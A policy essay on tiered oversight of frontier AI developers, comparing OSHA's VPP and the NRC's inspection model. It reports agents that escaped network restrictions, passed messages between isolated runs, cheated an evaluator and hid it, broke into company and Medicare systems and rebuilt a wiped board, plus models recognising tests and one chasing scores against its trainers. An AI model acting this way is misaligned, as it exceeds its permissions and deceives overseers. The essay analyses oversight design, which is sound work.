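In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It followed many good security practices and had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while the later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run. There were 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15 hours and $168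 of computing. The institute had spent five months on the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to hold out much longer.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. But a second tester, Irregular, also found a large jump. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two generations on FrontierCyber, a set of hacking challenges using real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which requires a complete attack.

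| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs that succeeded | None | All 11 |
| FrontierCyber, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

OpenAI says it also strengthened the safeguards. Its *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the new model is better at doing only what it has permission to do. If this is true, OpenAI did what one would hope for from a well-rated developer, and a rating based on its conduct would have remained accurate.

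These are OpenAI's own figures, though, and attackers can try more than once. If each independent attempt has an 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tries eight times has about a 51 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). OpenAI monitors high-risk accounts more closely, which should catch some of those people.

The larger difficulty is that the same lapse now does more harm. GPT-6 Astra can break into Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol could not do, so anyone who got around Astra's safeguards would gain that ability. A developer can be as careful as it was a few months earlier, and deserve the same rating for conduct, while the consequences of a mistake have become far worse.

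### Models that recognise a test

Developers' technical reports on new models in 2026 describe some that showed signs of knowing when they were in a test.

This undermines a rating much as giving a VPP site weeks to prepare for a visit does. Tests can miss bad behaviour for other reasons too. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model called Hacker-Opus, which pursued high scores even when this conflicted with what its trainers intended. It showed a strong tendency to join a simulated attack on another company, but Anthropic's automated tests did not flag it as severely misaligned.

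Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by reading records of a model's ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test. They can also visit unannounced, as inspectors of food factories and nuclear materials do. Both methods require regular access to the company, so exempting a developer from outside scrutiny would remove the best check on its own test results.

### Trouble that took months to surface

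At OSHA and the NRC, a bad event is often what starts a downgrade. Somebody has to notice it first.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings of a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

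The Australian case took longer. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the rest from documents tabled in parliament:

- By 12 August, up to 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had documented it.
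- On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed a government inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public.
- Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.
- The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email, three months after the breach.

Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long". A 72-hour reporting deadline that ran from the company's discovery would have shortened the delay by about 26 days, but it would not have affected the 54 days before the discovery.

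AI companies have one big advantage over refineries and nuclear plants because they can record nearly everything their agents do and search the records later. Nobody can do that with the acid that dripped onto a reactor for four years. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". After OpenAI's disclosures, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations.

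Incidents can come to light if the company looks for them. Anthropic looked only after a competitor had made a public disclosure. If a year without recorded incidents brought relief from testing, developers would have a reason not to search too hard, and the one that searched most thoroughly might end up with the worst record. Regulators could counter this by giving developers credit for problems they find themselves, as the NRC does for operators, but they would need a way to confirm that the developer found the problem first.

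### Downgrading one company out of five

OSHA was reluctant to remove sites from VPP even though hardly any of them mattered to the national economy. Frontier developers do matter to the economy, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments also rely on them for their own operations. They cite an estimate that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. Taking away a top rating might disrupt investments on that scale. With only five companies, downgrades would also be so rare that each one would be a political event.

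Supervisors may also grow too friendly with the companies they oversee. Wills lists this as a risk of his own proposal, particularly where companies can pay much more than the government does.

Other evidence suggests that the government would be willing to tighten oversight of a leading AI company. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*. A government willing to delay these companies' products would presumably also be willing to order extra tests. The SIPA presentation reports that bank supervisors usually identify troubled banks before they fail, and that stricter supervision leads to more and faster closures, although many of those banks must have been small.

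But neither of the June interventions was a downgrade under a published scheme that set out the grounds for a downgrade and how to reverse it. Officials would find it easier to act regularly if the first step were mild, like the NRC's Column 2. Two more weeks of testing and a public notice would embarrass a developer, especially one preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic is, but would not threaten its survival.

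### Mistakes too rare or too large to learn from

Deaths at 30 sites gave OSHA evidence that its follow-up was failing. The NRC learned from Davis-Besse without a meltdown. Earned relief can improve with experience only if wrong ratings do limited harm and happen often enough for someone to see a pattern.

Suppose relief saves a developer $40 million a year. If a disaster would cost $1 billion, the relief is worth having unless it raises the yearly chance of that disaster by more than 4 percentage points. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the limit is 0.04 points. An increase of 0.04 points at each of five developers would cause, on average, one extra disaster every 500 years. No regulator could tell from the record of disasters whether the added risk exceeded that limit, so it would have to rely on tests and judgement from the start.

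Supporters can fairly say that the incidents of 2026 were small and that people learned from them. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records. Australia held a rapid review and plans an AI safety law for 2027. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. It's reasonable to expect more near misses before anything terrible happens, and each is a chance to correct a rating.

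The UN panel was less hopeful, warning that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable ones. OpenAI's first repair is not encouraging either. The company rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built another board within days of the tests restarting.

### One developer under two schemes

A hypothetical developer, Tarn, illustrates how the OSHA and NRC approaches would differ. In January, after a year without problems, the regulator gives Tarn its top rating. In April Tarn's staff start using a much more capable model, which the company releases in May. In mid-June one of its AI agents breaks into a hospital's network, and Tarn takes eight weeks to find out, about as long as OpenAI took in the Medicare case.

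Under an exemption modelled on the VPP, Tarn skips routine outside testing until a full review in three years. It sends in a self-evaluation every February and must report incidents within 72 hours. Under a baseline modelled on the ROP, four evaluators work at Tarn all year. They test each major model and read a sample of the agents' records every week.

| | Exemption | Baseline with added scrutiny |
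|---|---|---|
| January: top rating | Outside testing stops | Evaluators stay |
| April: staff start using the new model | The regulator doesn't know | Evaluators check whether Tarn's monitors can keep up with it, and record any gap |
| May: release | The regulator reads Tarn's own report | The regulator also has the evaluators' results |
| Mid-June: break-in | Nobody outside Tarn notices, unless the hospital does | Evaluators may see it in their weekly sample |
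| Mid-August: Tarn finds the break-in | The regulator hears within 72 hours and sends investigators who have to learn Tarn's systems | Evaluators who know the systems start work the same day |
| Autumn: next model | Tarn's title is suspended, but outside testing resumes only if the regulator ends the rating | Extra tests, and a check for similar faults elsewhere at Tarn |

The baseline's main advantage is that the evaluators might find a gap in the monitors in April, giving Tarn a chance to close it and perhaps prevent the June break-in. Under the exemption, the regulator first hears of the problem in August.

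The weekly sample is less dependable. If the break-in left traces in 40 records and evaluators read a random 2 per cent of all records, they have a 55 per cent chance of reading at least one of the 40 (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). If it left a trace in only one record, the chance is 2 per cent. Evaluators also have to understand what they are reading, which the resident inspector at Davis-Besse did not.

Copying the NRC exactly would be a mistake. It allows itself 255 days to settle the colour rating of a serious finding, so a problem found in mid-August could stay unrated until late April. By then Tarn might have replaced the model involved. An AI regulator would have to add the extra tests before settling the rating.

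The baseline can also delay a release when nothing is wrong. Tarn did have a problem, but if its staff had upgraded the monitors in March, the evaluators would have spent the spring confirming that everything worked, and the release might have waited for them. Supporters of relief are right that evaluators will usually find no problems at a good company.

### Designs in between

A regulator could require less paperwork from well-rated developers while still testing their models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants developers to report every three months on how far they have automated AI research, and to report important changes within four business days. A top-rated developer could file the regular report once a year but still have to meet the deadline for important changes. If the rating were wrong, the regulator would have missed three routine reports a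 year but would still have tested the developer's models.

Testing would then work much as Third Way's *Check before launch* proposes, with an independent evaluation of every new frontier model from any company. Any decision to block a release would be temporary and reversible.

Under this design, less paperwork may be too small a reward to change developers' behaviour. The regulator could add a larger reward by testing the best-rated developers' models first. Those models would still get the full set of tests, and at the revenue assumed earlier, each day saved would be worth about $2.7 million to the developer. Other developers would wait longer, so this works only while the queue is short.

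Ratings could also lapse with each new model. The developer would keep its marks for conduct, but any relief would stop until evaluators had tested the new model with its safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting even earlier, with notice to the government before each frontier training run and eventually a risk assessment. This approach would directly address the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

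The hard part is deciding what counts as new, because developers change their models all the time, as Ball points out. Charnock and colleagues suggest several triggers for a fresh assessment, including a major gain in capability, more computing power or tools for the model, and changes to monitoring or to agents' permissions. If a trigger came every 13 weeks and testing took four weeks, the relief would apply for the other nine. A developer that made such changes every month would get almost no relief, which seems right because the regulator's knowledge of it would always be out of date.

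A developer's regulatory relief could end automatically after a serious incident. Unlike a VPP site on inactive status, the developer would lose its exemption the same day, even if it kept its title. Officials would not have to accuse the company of anything or resist its lobbying to end the exemption.

Automatic suspension gives developers a reason to hide incidents. If a hidden incident has a one-in-five chance of being discovered, a company that cares only about money will hide it unless the penalty for hiding it costs more than five times as much as the suspension. The regulator could make the suspension short, perhaps a month, for an incident that the developer finds and reports promptly, and much longer for one that somebody else discovers. Evaluators who read the records themselves would also make discovery more likely.

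Whoever decides on ratings should have no stake in how many developers hold a rating. OSHA's regional VPP managers had such a stake because they also recruited sites. Evaluators stationed at an AI company would be in a similar position if they decided its rating, since they need the staff's cooperation every day and may hope to work there later. Charnock et al. suggest rotating these evaluators, making them wait before they take a job with a developer, and having colleagues from outside the company review their findings.

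Tiered oversight would also need an institution to decide who gets relief. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* proposes that the federal government lead the testing through a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let accredited private verifiers help with the examinations but leave every binding consequence to the government. Either arrangement could separate the people who run the tests from those who decide on relief. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add a named official for each decision, with a record of who objected and what happened to the objection.

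They also want proof that a power to stop something works, either from actual use or from a test in front of an independent observer. A regulator could test its power to withdraw relief by suspending one randomly chosen developer's relief for two weeks each year. This would show whether the regulator still had enough evaluators to resume full testing, and the suspension would carry no stigma because everyone would know it was a drill.
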